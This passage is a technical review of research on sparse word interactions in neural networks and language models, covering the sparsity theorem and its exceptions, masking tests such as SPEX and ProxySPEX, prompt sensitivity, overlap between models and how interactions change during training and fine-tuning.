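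Long proofs raise a similar problem. Suppose the conclusion of a thousand-word proof depends on 20 particular words, and the score rises only if all of them are visible. With half the text visible, the chance that all 20 are visible is less than one in a million, so $p$ has to be at least 20, and $n^p$ is at least $10^{60}$. Again, one interaction is enough to describe the score. The description becomes long only if the model can still reach the conclusion with some gaps in the text but not with others, because each exception needs its own interactions.

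Parity, whether a count is odd or even, produces dense interactions. Suppose the input is a row of ten 1s, masking a digit turns it into a 0, and the score is +1 if the number of remaining 1s is odd and −1 if it is even. An interaction among $k$ digits then has size $2^k$, and its sign flips each time $k$ increases by one. At the usual 5% threshold, 386 of the 1,024 sets of digits are salient.

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested this case themselves by training a three-layer network on 1,000 random ten-digit sequences until it judged the parity of all of them correctly. The value of $p$ was between 9.9 and 19.7. Even at the lower value, $n^p$ is about 8 billion, although only 1,024 sets exist.

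They concede several exceptions, including parity. Interactions can also be dense if the scores contain random noise, if any one of many inputs is enough to trigger an effect, or if the score is a periodic function such as the sine of a sum. They say that noise can be removed, and that a large OR pattern, such as one blue patch among many being enough to indicate sky, can count as one concept. They think parity is not typical of classification. They say they aimed to find conditions that lead to sparsity, not to guarantee it in every network.

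That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less reassuring about language models, because people ask them to count, do arithmetic and work out dates. For example, if a question adds several delays to a weekday, the answer is a periodic function of their sum.

### The 2026 version of the theorem

Zhang and colleagues have since replaced the three conditions with two. They keep monotonicity, and they require the average score to change smoothly as more words become visible:

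$$\left|\bar v^{(i+2)}-2\bar v^{(i+1)}+\bar v^{(i)}\right|\le\frac{C}{n}.$$

Here $\bar v^{(i)}$ is the average score with $i$ words visible, on a scale where the fully masked text scores 0 and the full text scores just under 1. The constant $C$ limits how much the gain from one more word can differ from the gain from the next. There is no longer an order limit or a value of $p$. The new limit on the number of salient interactions is

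$$U=\frac{B}{\eta\,\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is both the salience threshold and the largest error allowed in matching the scores. To find $B$, the researchers add up the effects within each order, take the absolute sizes of those sums, and look for the smallest total that can reproduce the average scores. The share that survives cancellation within the orders is $\eta$.

If the average score rises in a straight line, $B$ is about 1. The researchers set $\epsilon$ at about 0.02 on this scale, and $\eta$ averaged 0.376 for their language models. These values give a limit of about 133 interactions, out of roughly 2,000 possible AND and OR interactions for ten words. If $\eta$ is only 0.1, the limit is 500. $\eta$ was above 0.1 for more than 96% of the language-model samples.

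These measurements are useful because they address the main gap in the earlier proof, but they don't close it, since Zhang and colleagues measured $\eta$ rather than deriving it. They also estimated typical values of $B$ from 10,000 randomly generated curves for each setting, and reported the value that 95% of the curves stayed below. That value isn't guaranteed to hold for every network, and real models may not produce curves like the random ones.

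### What transformers find hard to learn

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) independently supports part of the group's argument. It studies the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, using a measure called average sensitivity. For a function with a yes-or-no answer, this is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, averaged over all possible inputs. For the parity of $n$ bits it is $n$, because flipping any bit changes the answer. It is roughly $\sqrt n$ for a majority vote and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

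We can write any function of bits as a weighted sum of parities over different subsets $P$ of the bits. If $\lambda_P$ is the weight of each subset's parity, the average sensitivity is

$$\sum_{P}\lambda_P^2\,|P|.$$

A sensitive function therefore has a lot of weight on large subsets.

Hahn and Rofin proved that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the length of the input, tiny random changes to its parameters will substantially change its output on long inputs. Transformers can compute parity, but the parameter settings that do so are isolated, which makes them hard to find by training. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the input got longer. The solutions for majority, the first bit and the average of the bits were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with length.

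The theorem applies to a transformer of any fixed size if its layers are wide compared with their number, so adding parameters doesn't remove the difficulty on long enough inputs. The amount of training data can matter, though. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on part of a random ten-bit function, the transformers filled in the rest with a less sensitive function than the real one. The difference was larger when they had seen fewer examples. A preference for simple functions matters most where the training data don't determine the answer, so a model with much more data might learn more of the complicated exceptions.

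Architecture also seems to matter. Older recurrent networks learn parity easily, and what they learn works on longer inputs too. At least for tasks like parity, this is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai group's claim that sparsity depends on the task, not the architecture.

A function can also have low sensitivity but high order. For example, a function that is true only when all ten of its bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of about 0.02, because flipping a random bit of a random input almost never changes the answer. But its only interaction involves all ten bits. A preference for low sensitivity therefore makes functions like parity unlikely, but it doesn't rule out functions like the bill.

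The proof is also limited to very long inputs, functions with a single output, and encoders, in which every position can use the whole input. Most chatbots are built on decoders, in which each token can use only the tokens before it. The proof describes how fragile the solutions are but does not follow the training process.

To find the parity of a long sequence, a model can write out intermediate steps, giving the parity so far after each bit. Each new result then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the sequence is. In their experiments, such solutions remained stable for sequences of around 300 bits.

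The number of interactions then depends on what we treat as the input. If we keep the written steps fixed, the final answer depends on two things and has at most three interactions. If we mask bits of the original sequence and let the model rewrite its steps each time, the final answer is the parity of the whole sequence, and the interactions are as dense as before. Similarly, each line of a proof may depend on only a few earlier lines, while the conclusion depends on all the premises.

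The sparsity theorem concerns the score of one next token, so it is most plausible for individual reasoning steps. Lou and colleagues likewise say that their measurements may not fully describe multi-step reasoning.

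## Tests on short prompts and on long texts

The sparsity theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of interactions, so the actual number has to be measured. The Shanghai group first measured a language model in the 2023 study by Shen and colleagues, which tested only OPT-1.3B. Results from one model with 1.3 billion parameters can't settle the question for large language models in general, but later tests on short prompts have mostly followed the same plan.

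### Masking sentences in OPT-1.3B

Shen's group had OPT-1.3B write sentences about physics, medicine, art, machine learning and other subjects. They then replaced parts of the text before a chosen word with the padding token, in every combination, and calculated the AND interactions in the model's score for that word. In their plots, a few interactions are strong and the rest are close to zero.

To test whether a small number of interactions was enough, the researchers kept only the strongest 50, 100, 150 or 200 and used them to predict the score of every masked version of the text. For a twelve-word text, 200 interactions would be about 5% of the 4,096 possible. The predictions followed the real scores well, and the error usually shrank when they kept more interactions.

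The study presents this result as plots rather than as an average error, which makes it hard to compare with later work. Its error measure may also understate the errors. The researchers sorted the masked versions by their real scores and calculated how much the errors varied within each neighbourhood of about 50 versions. Their formula subtracts a term that appears to be the average error in the neighbourhood. If so, predictions that were all two points too low would count as having no error.

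The second experiment tested whether the same interactions recur in similar sentences that lead to the same word. One pair was "Diabetes is a disease that affects the body's ability to use" and "Diabetes is a condition that impairs the body's ability to use". To compare two sentences, the researchers measured each interaction's strength in both, added up the smaller value for each interaction, and divided by the sum of the larger values. Suppose "ability" has an effect of 4 in one sentence and 3 in the other, and "body's" has an effect of 1 in the first sentence only. The similarity is then (3 + 0) / (4 + 1), or 0.6.

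The average similarity was 0.565 for the five strongest interactions in each sentence, 0.454 for the strongest 20 and 0.416 for the strongest 30. As in the smaller networks, the strongest interactions recur more reliably than the rest. But these figures are modest for sentences that say nearly the same thing. The comparison includes only interactions among words that both sentences contain, so an interaction involving "disease" or "condition" can't lower the similarity. Differences in strength do lower it, and two lists of the same interactions would score only 0.5 if every effect in one were half as large as in the other. The study gives no figure for unrelated sentences, which would have helped us judge how high 0.565 is.

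### Concepts that are single words

The study lists the strongest interactions for six texts, two of which led the model to a wrong answer. The table shows some of these interactions.

| End of the text | Next word | Strong interactions |
|---|---|---|
| "through electrical and" | chemical | "electrical" + "and" 4.82; "electrical" 3.46; "through" + "electrical" + "and" −2.37 |
| "described by Newton's laws of" | motion | "laws" 5.99; "Newton's" 3.73; "Newton's" + "laws" 1.10 |
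| "that can cause serious" | liver | "serious" 4.54; "hepatitis B" 3.99 |
| "uniform motion in a straight" | line | "straight" 9.65; "laws" + "straight" 0.62 |
| "was born in the village of" | Newton (wrong) | "Newton" 6.26; "village" + "of" 1.57; "Physicist" 1.29 |
| "The name of remain kid is" | Drake (wrong) | "Drake" 6.94; "name" 1.15; "kids" + "Drake" 0.64 |

In five of the six texts, the strongest "interaction" is a single word. One of these words is "straight", whose effect of 9.65 multiplies the odds that the next word is "line" by about 15,000. But "straight" comes immediately before the predicted word, so a table of common word pairs would also predict "line".

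These lists support the claim that few interactions matter for a prediction. They are much weaker evidence that words act together, which is the theory's distinctive claim. If single words account for most of each prediction, a method that gives each word one number would explain these predictions nearly as well. The texts were also easy cases, because Shen's group explained the word to which the model gave the highest probability, and several of these words complete stock phrases such as "Newton's laws of motion".

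Calling the single words concepts adds little to the explanation of the model's two mistakes. In the first, the model had to say where Isaac Newton was born. In the second, it had to name a third child after being given the names Luis and Drake. Both times it repeated a name from the prompt, and the strongest "concept" was that name, so the model might just have been copying.

Shen's group suggest that OPT-1.3B got Newton's birthplace wrong because it hadn't been trained on biographies, but this is a guess. They traced the second mistake to a line break at the start of the prompt, just before "Mike", the correct answer. Without the line break, the model would have answered correctly. The list of interactions showed that "Drake" pushed the model towards the wrong name, but not that the line break caused the mistake.

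### Multiple-choice questions and small changes of wording

Researchers have since repeated the short-prompt test on many more models. Lou and colleagues sampled 20 prompts for each model-dataset pair and again found a few strong interactions among many weak ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest test, on 50 open models. This study isn't independent of the earlier work, because Wen Shen, the first author of the 2023 study, also led this one.

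Qin's group gave the models multiple-choice questions and explained the score for the correct answer. They masked words in the question and the options, but not the surrounding template, such as "Answers:" and "A." The strongest 3% or 5% of the interactions were enough to closely match the scores on all masked versions.

Those percentages can amount to a long list. One of the questions, "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", has 13 words including its four one-word options. Those words have 16,384 possible AND and OR interactions, so 3% is about 490 and 5% is about 820. Both numbers are several times the 50 to 150 that the Shanghai group gives as typical for a language model. A good match with the top 3% doesn't show whether a shorter list would also have worked.

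Qin's group then made changes to the template that shouldn't matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". They called an interaction stable if its effect kept its sign and stayed between half and double its original size. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. When the new template changed the model's answer, only 2.7% to 6.8% of the salient interactions were stable. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, with 60% to 80% unstable in the examples the researchers plotted.

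This instability is a serious problem for the view that each salient interaction is a concept the model has learned about animals and eggs. We would expect such a concept to remain when text elsewhere in the prompt changes from lowercase to capitals. Some of the instability probably comes from interactions near the threshold, where a small absolute change can halve the effect. Interactions among many words were also the least stable, and noise distorts those most. The claim that a small number of interactions is enough is less affected, because a short list can match the scores under each template even if the lists differ.

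### How SPEX searches a long text

All these tests require the model's score on every masked version, so they stop at a dozen or so words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a method that handles about 1,000 input parts without checking every combination. The method relies on sparsity to make the search possible. The Berkeley group knew the Shanghai group's results but used its own method, models and tests.

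SPEX describes the scores with a Fourier transform, which breaks a function into simple patterns of plus and minus signs. For every set of visible words $S$, the score is

$$v(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The sum runs over all sets of words $T$. Each set's Fourier coefficient, $F(T)$, is added if an even number of the words in $T$ are visible and subtracted if an odd number are. In the invented scores for "green hand", the coefficients are −1.7 for the empty set, −1.05 for "green", −1.2 for "hand" and 0.95 for the pair. When both words are visible, the coefficients for "green" and "hand" are subtracted, so the total is −1.7 + 1.05 + 1.2 + 0.95 = 1.5, the correct score.

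SPEX looks for the large coefficients in five steps:

1. Set up eight switches, each of which flips a random half of the words between visible and masked. The 256 settings of the switches give 256 masked versions. Do this three times with different random switches.
2. Repeat each set of 256 versions many times, each time first flipping some words according to a fixed plan. For a text of 600 words there are 51 rounds, including one without any flips. Run the model on all the versions, which takes 39,168 runs.
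3. Apply the Fourier transform to each set of 256 scores. The result is 256 bins, each containing the sum of all the coefficients that the eight switches can't tell apart. If few coefficients are large, many bins will have only one large coefficient in them.
4. Work out which words that coefficient belongs to. Flipping an odd number of its words reverses its sign, and flipping an even number leaves it alone. The signs across the rounds therefore identify the set of words. The plan for the flips comes from an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to recover a message from a noisy signal.
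5. Subtract each coefficient found from its bins in all three sets. This may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that used to have two. Repeat until nothing new turns up.

A text of 600 words has over 600 billion sets of five words. SPEX doesn't have to check each one, but it can miss some that matter. Kang's group set the code for sets of up to about five words, and they warn that the method can fail if the coefficients aren't sparse.

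### Why the Berkeley group gave up AND interactions

Some of the same researchers had earlier designed a search for AND interactions, but it failed in practice because these interactions amplify noise in the scores. If each of the 1,024 scores for a ten-word text has an independent error of about 0.01, the error in the ten-word AND interaction is typically about 0.3. A Fourier coefficient averages the same scores with different signs, so its error is about 0.0003.

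Nothing is lost in principle, because the AND interactions follow from the coefficients:

$$I(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

For "green" and "hand" this gives 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, the same effect as before. The factor $(-2)^{|S|}$ explains the noise, since for ten words it multiplies any error by 1,024. One coefficient also contributes to the AND effects of all its subsets, so a list that is short in one form can be long in the other.

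### How well a short list predicts scores on long texts

Kang's group tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. DistilBERT, a small classifier, judged whether each review was positive, and the input parts were the review's words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a generative language model, answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from DROP, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a passage. The input parts were sentences for HotpotQA and words for DROP.

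They measured faithfulness on 10,000 random masks per text, none of which SPEX had used to build its list. A faithfulness of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average score. The table compares SPEX with a method that gives each part a single number and ignores combinations.

| Text | Parts | Faithfulness of SPEX | Faithfulness of single parts | Coefficients found |
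|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 370 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 114 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 73 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | 36 |

Combinations clearly matter in these tasks. On the shortest HotpotQA texts, single sentences account for 38% of the variation in the scores, while the SPEX list accounts for 87%. This is better evidence for joint effects than the lists from OPT-1.3B. The questions were chosen to show such effects, since answering them requires combining several facts.

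The results for long texts are more mixed. With the generating model, a few dozen coefficients account for roughly half to two thirds of the variation on most of the texts. That is a lot for so few coefficients, but the unexplained third to half might come from thousands of weak interactions, or from strong ones that SPEX failed to find.

SPEX finds fewer coefficients in longer texts, but this doesn't show that longer texts need fewer, because faithfulness mostly falls as well. SPEX probably finds fewer because its runs provide less information relative to the number of possible combinations. The number of runs grows from about 16,000 for a text of ten words to about 43,000 for one of a thousand, while the number of combinations grows much faster. DistilBERT's standard form also reads at most 512 tokens, so the last words of the longest reviews may have had no effect.

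For long texts, it means little that SPEX uses a tiny share of the possible coefficients. With a thousand words, any list that fits on a computer would contain far less than $10^{-100}$ of them. The share is more meaningful for the shortest reviews, where SPEX used an average of 37% of the possible coefficients.

Random masks also provide little information about how the model handles the complete text. In a 600-word text, nearly every mask leaves between 270 and 330 words visible, so faithfulness is measured on text with about half its words missing. Kang's group partly made up for this with a test that starts from the complete text. They used each method's formula to choose a few parts to remove. On long inputs, removing the parts SPEX chose changed the model's score more than removing those chosen by single-part methods.

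### Fitting trees first

For a large model, tens of thousands of runs per text is too many. The same group's follow-up, *ProxySPEX*, needs about a tenth as many for the same faithfulness. It gets there by training a cheap stand-in for the model:

1. Mask a random half of the words, on average, and record the model's score. Repeat this a few thousand times.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees that ask whether particular words are visible, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
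3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients. At each question in a tree, the average of the two branches goes to the sets without that word, and half the difference between them goes to the sets with it.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients.
5. Optionally, adjust their values to fit the recorded scores better.

A tree that splits on "green" and then on "hand" would have the four invented scores at its ends. Step 3 turns these scores into the four coefficients given earlier.

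Trees are a good choice because they find combinations gradually. They usually fit an effect of "never" first, and then fit how that effect depends on "fails". This works if strong combinations come with strong subsets, so the researchers checked whether they do. They ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its faithfulness was above 0.9. For each set of words or image patches on the list of strongest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and looked for the smaller set on the same list. On average, they found it more than 80% of the time.

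Part of this pattern may be a by-product of the Fourier transform. Suppose "green" and "hand" had only a joint effect, of 3.8. The coefficients for the pair, for each word and for the empty set would then all have a size of 0.95. A model that relied on a few AND interactions would therefore produce nonzero coefficients for all the subsets of those interactions, even if none of the smaller sets mattered separately. The pattern helps the trees, but it doesn't show that language models build complicated concepts out of simpler ones.

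The check adds to the earlier results because the reviews had 256 to 512 words. With its usual number of runs, SPEX reached a faithfulness of only 0.76 on reviews of about that length. If more runs raise faithfulness above 0.9, some of the variation seemed unexplained only because the search was limited. Nobody has shown the same for the answers that a generative model writes.

In tests on DistilBERT and on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the researchers also found that about 200 coefficients predicted the scores as well as all the coefficients from the trees. This compares the short list only with the trees, so any error the trees make remains. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) introduces a successor, ProxySHAP, which calculates interaction scores directly from the trees without a short list. The more coefficients ProxySPEX keeps, the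 closer its results come to those of ProxySHAP, but keeping more takes much more computation. The choice of 200 is therefore partly meant to keep the list readable.

*ProxySPEX* tested generated answers on 50 HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words. Its main text lists Llama models with eight billion parameters, but its appendix lists the three-billion-parameter model from the earlier study. On 1,000 unseen masks per text, its method was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a single-part method, on average across datasets. This advantage kept growing with more runs because the single-part method stopped improving.

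Trees did poorly on artificial functions made of ten unrelated five-word sets, where none of the smaller sets within them had any effect. ProxySPEX could therefore fail on a language model that depended on such combinations, even if the model were simple.

### Few terms, but not necessarily concepts

The Berkeley results are the best independent support for the claim that a few word combinations account for each prediction. They come from a different team, which used a different formula and tested it on masks left out of the fitting. The support is strong for short texts and moderate for long ones.

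This doesn't justify calling the combinations concepts, and the Berkeley group doesn't call them that. The coefficient of 0.95 for "green" and "hand" raises the score when both words are visible and also when both are masked, which no ordinary concept would do. The Shanghai group also requires a concept to recur across texts, but the Berkeley group explained each text separately and didn't test whether the same combinations recur in others.

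One puzzle in the study changes the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, leaving no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. A single-word method attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong combination of four words, made up of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever".

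In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) replaced those words with synonyms. Replacing only "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but when they replaced all four words, the model almost stopped failing. This is more convincing than a good fit on masked text, because the combination correctly predicted the effect of a change that a person might make.

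But the four words are hardly a concept by themselves. A natural guess is that the model associates them with the famous version of the puzzle and gives that version's answer. The concept would then be the trolley problem, and the four words would be the evidence for it in this text. Different words could presumably trigger the same association in another text.

### Larger models, whole answers and long reasoning

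The tests on long texts used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The puzzle shows that SPEX can work on a closed commercial model, since it needs only the output scores, but one short puzzle isn't enough to determine how many interactions such a model typically uses. A larger model might also process long texts differently. For example, its output might depend on a detail on page 40 that would have no effect on a small model's output.

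The HotpotQA and DROP tests scored more than a single next token. They used the average log-probability per token of the model's original answer, which the researchers had told the model to keep as short as possible. An average works well for a three-word answer, but in a 500-token answer, an interaction that adds 2 to the log-probability of one token adds only 0.004 to the average. If every token depended on a few interactions of its own, the whole answer could depend on thousands, each with too small an effect on the average to detect. The measure also keeps the original answer fixed, so it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

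Reasoning models also require more computation, because the model must reason again each time a word in the question is masked. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per run, the 39,168 runs for a 600-word question would take about 390 million tokens. ProxySPEX might need 40 million, which is still a lot for one answer. The reasoning can also differ between runs on the same input, which would add noise to every score.

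It takes less computation to keep the written reasoning and measure which parts of the text influenced later parts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tests one such method, CAGE, on Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B. CAGE accounts for the causal influence between parts of the text, and it beat ordinary attribution in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. The intermediate text evidently matters for a faithful explanation. But attribution scores each part of the text separately, so the experiment doesn't measure how many combinations of parts a long chain of reasoning depends on.

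## What changes with size and training, and what models share

The 2023 question concerned two differences between language models and smaller networks, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. To separate their effects, one could train models of several sizes on the same text, train one model on several amounts of text, and compare the interactions. The available evidence is less direct. It comes from comparing models that companies had already released, and from tracking interactions as small networks were trained and larger ones fine-tuned.

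### More parameters within one series

Models in one series, such as Qwen2.5, differ mainly in size, because they usually share a design and much of their training data. Qin and colleagues compared models within six series, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They didn't ask whether larger models have fewer interactions, but whether their interactions are more stable when the formatting of the prompt changes. If an interaction has effect $a$ with one template and $b$ with another, its instability is

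$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2}.$$

The instability is 0 if the effect stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles and 2 if it changes sign. Qin's group rescaled the effects so that the largest had size 1, then averaged the instability over all interactions that were salient with either template.

Within a series, larger models had more stable interactions. Of the 50 models in the study, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was the most stable, with an average instability of 1.27, and Mistral-7B-v0.3 was the least stable, with 1.75. Even 1.27 is high, since it is what we would get if every effect grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5.

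Most of the improvement was in interactions among at most a third of the words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable, and size made little difference to them. The same pattern appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased or reordered instructions, which are a harder test than changes to capitals and punctuation.

Stability depended on more than size. Fine-tuned models were almost always more stable than the base models they came from. Adding one worked example to the prompt also made models considerably more stable, although it doesn't change any parameters. Mixture-of-experts models were less stable than ordinary ones, even with similar numbers of active parameters. Qin's group think this is because changing the template can send the same words through different parts of the network. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so we can't simply assume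 that the trend with size applies to it.

None of this shows that larger models need fewer interactions. Lou and colleagues give the usual range of 50 to 150 per prompt and report no trend with model size.

### Fifteen models on the same prompts

Lou and colleagues asked whether different models have the same interactions. They compared pairs of models, drawn from fifteen, on 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each sentence, they chose ten meaningful words to mask and explained a next token that both models ranked highly. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models, with the same type (AND or OR) and sign.

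For each prediction, models shared between 2 and 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 of each model's interactions were not shared. These ranges suggest that each model had about 80 interactions, in which case more than 70% were unshared even when the overlap was largest. The shared interactions were stronger on average and involved fewer words, but on some prompts the unshared ones dominated.

Ten words allow 2,046 AND and OR interactions, so two random lists of 80 would have about three in common by chance, one or two of them with the same sign. An overlap of 22 is far above that level, but an overlap of 2 is not. Random lists would also tend to share their simpler interactions. Two models that each picked five of the ten single words at random would share half of their picks, while two that each picked 20 of the 252 five-word sets would share about 8%. Lou and colleagues don't report a chance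 level, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' tendency to share simpler interactions was learned.

### How a minority of interactions can account for most of the score

The main result of the study is that shared interactions account for 61% to 77% of the score among the more advanced models. To calculate this, Lou's group add up the effects of a model's shared interactions to get $V_{\text{shared}}$ and the effects of its other interactions to get $V_{\text{other}}$. The share is

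$$\kappa=\frac{|V_{\text{shared}}|}{|V_{\text{shared}}|+|V_{\text{other}}|},$$

averaged over the prompts and over the two models in the pair. The calculation leaves out the score of the fully masked text.

Suppose a model has ten shared interactions that each raise the score by 0.3, and 70 others that each change it by 0.1. If 40 of the others raise the score and 30 lower it, they add a net 1, while the shared interactions add 3, or 75% of the net total. But the absolute sizes of the others add up to 7, so by size the shared interactions make up only 30%. The figure of 61% to 77% therefore depends heavily on how much the other interactions cancel.

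Lou and colleagues regard this cancellation as a sign of noise, and it could well be. If the 70 small effects had random signs, their sum would typically be only about 0.8. But a real pattern can also produce strong cancellation. In the earlier example, a model follows a simple rule, adding one point when at least three of ten legal terms are present. Describing that rule takes 56 OR interactions, of which 45 have an effect of +1, ten have −8 and one has +36. The sizes of these effects add up to 161, but the effects themselves add up to just 1.

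We also can't discard interactions just because their effects cancel on the full text. Masking some words removes some of the effects, and the rest may no longer cancel. An explanation that kept only the shared interactions might therefore match the model reasonably well on the full text but fail on masked versions of it.

### Why the more advanced models agree more

The pairs with the highest shares included Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, LLaMA3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. Pairs with BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large or Falcon-7B had lower shares. Size alone can't explain this, because Falcon-7B is nearly as large as LLaMA3-8B. Developers have generally trained newer models on more text and selected it more carefully, so size, data and training recipe vary together in this comparison.

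Some of the pairs also differ in other ways. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text, so they are poorly suited to predicting the next token. The DeepSeek model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further, so its agreement with LLaMA3-8B is not between independent models. High shares also occurred between unrelated families, such as Qwen and Llama, which is more informative.

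The choice of token may also favour the advanced models. Lou's group added the two models' ranks for each candidate token and chose the token with the lowest total. Two good models will often rank the same token first. With a weaker pair, the chosen token may be one that neither model ranked first, and their reasons for predicting it are then less likely to match.

The group tested only selected pairs and describes its results as preliminary. It lacked the computing power to test larger models and didn't test closed ones, so we don't know whether the most capable models of 2026 agree even more.

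### Extracting what several networks have in common

The extraction procedure can make two models look more different than they are. In the invented scores for "green" and "hand", showing the words raises the score by 0.2, 0.5 and 4.5 for "green", "hand" and both. Two different lists reproduce these numbers exactly:

| Interaction | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| "green" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "hand" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
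| "green" AND "hand" | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| "green" OR "hand" | 0 | 0.2 |

The sizes in each list add up to 4.5, so the penalty meant to select the simplest description is the same for each list. Two models with identical scores could end up with different lists.

Chen and colleagues' joint extraction deals with this problem by favouring interactions that several networks share. If two networks had the scores in the example, the method could choose the same list for both without making either list less accurate.

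Joint extraction is a reasonable way to remove arbitrary differences between networks, but it could also hide real ones. One could check this by applying it to a trained network and a random one. If their overlap rose as much as it does for two trained networks, the increase would be little evidence of what the networks had learned.

The procedure that Lou and colleagues describe runs on each model separately, so it doesn't favour shared interactions. It may even understate the agreement between models. Their models shared at most 22 of about 80 interactions (28%), close to the 21% overlap that Chen and colleagues found between two runs on one BERT model. The two experiments used different models and settings, but some interactions that seemed specific to one model may just reflect an arbitrary choice in the extraction.

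### From a random network to overfitting

In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked interactions during the training of image classifiers, a network for 3D shapes and two small BERT models that classified film reviews by sentiment.

Before training, most of the interaction strength was in sets of medium order, because there are many more sets of medium size than small ones and the interaction formula amplifies random variation more in larger sets. Training then had two phases. In the first, the medium-order and high-order interactions shrank and those among a few inputs grew. In the second, the network gradually learned interactions of higher and higher order. The second phase started at about the time the network began to do worse on new examples than on its training examples, the usual sign of overfitting.

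The researchers explain this order by treating training as the gradual removal of noise from the network's parameters. They assume that the noise in whether an interaction takes effect has a variance of $2^k\sigma^2$ for a set of $k$ inputs, where $\sigma^2$ falls during training. The best effects $w_T$ the network can have at a given noise level are then those that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big(y_S-\sum_{T\subseteq S}w_T\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_T 2^{|T|}w_T^2.$$

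Here $y_S$ is the score that the fully trained network gives when only the inputs in $S$ are visible. The first term is the error in matching these scores. The second term is a penalty for each interaction, and the penalty doubles with every input added to the set.

In a simplified case where a network has to learn only one interaction, among $k$ inputs, the penalty reduces the best effect to a fraction $1/(1+4^k\sigma^2)$ of its final value. When the noise $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, a single input has 96% of its final effect, a set of three has 61% and a set of five has only 9%. When the noise falls to 0.0001, the set of five reaches 91%. Simple interactions therefore appear first, even if the complicated ones end up equally strong.

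The theoretical curves closely matched the real ones, but the researchers took the final interactions from the finished network and chose the value of $\sigma^2$ that best fit each stage. The match supports the theory's account of the order in which interactions appear. The theory doesn't predict how long each phase lasts or how many interactions the finished network has.

Two papers examine the link with overfitting more closely. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that during normal learning, interaction strength is highest for simple sets and declines with order, while the interactions associated with overfitting are concentrated at medium orders, as in a random network. *Technical Report* (2025) measures how well each interaction carries over to test data, instead of using order as a stand-in for quality. For example, if red features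 and a long beak together favour "flamingo" in the training pictures, they should do so in new pictures too. By this measure, training has three phases rather than two. In the phase the report identifies with overfitting, the network learns more complex interactions, which often carry over poorly.

This is worth measuring directly, because a complex interaction isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a model must use all ten amounts to add up a ten-item bill correctly.

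If overfitting is the main source of complex interactions, more training data should reduce their number, which would support the more optimistic guess from 2023. But with more data, a network could also learn more of the complicated exceptions, and we can't infer from the results on small networks which effect is larger in a language model. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so they may never go through the overfitting phase in the same way.

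### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning is easier to study because it starts from a finished model and is much shorter. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tracked interactions in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters while fine-tuning them on example prompts and answers for tasks including legal reasoning and recognising emotions. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

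In roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many interactions and gained few. Most of those lost involved many words, and their effects almost completely cancelled out. The models then gained many complex interactions whose effects also cancelled out, while the gap between their training and test errors grew. The interactions that lasted throughout training were mostly simple, and their effects became stronger.

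The researchers checked whether the interactions were specific to one model by looking for them in a second model with a different architecture. In most cases, the interactions also found in the second model made up more than half of the total strength of those that survived fine-tuning. For the interactions lost in fine-tuning, the share was close to zero. This measure adds up absolute sizes, so cancellation can't inflate it as it can inflate $\kappa$. It is therefore better evidence of agreement between models, though only for the interactions that survived fine-tuning.

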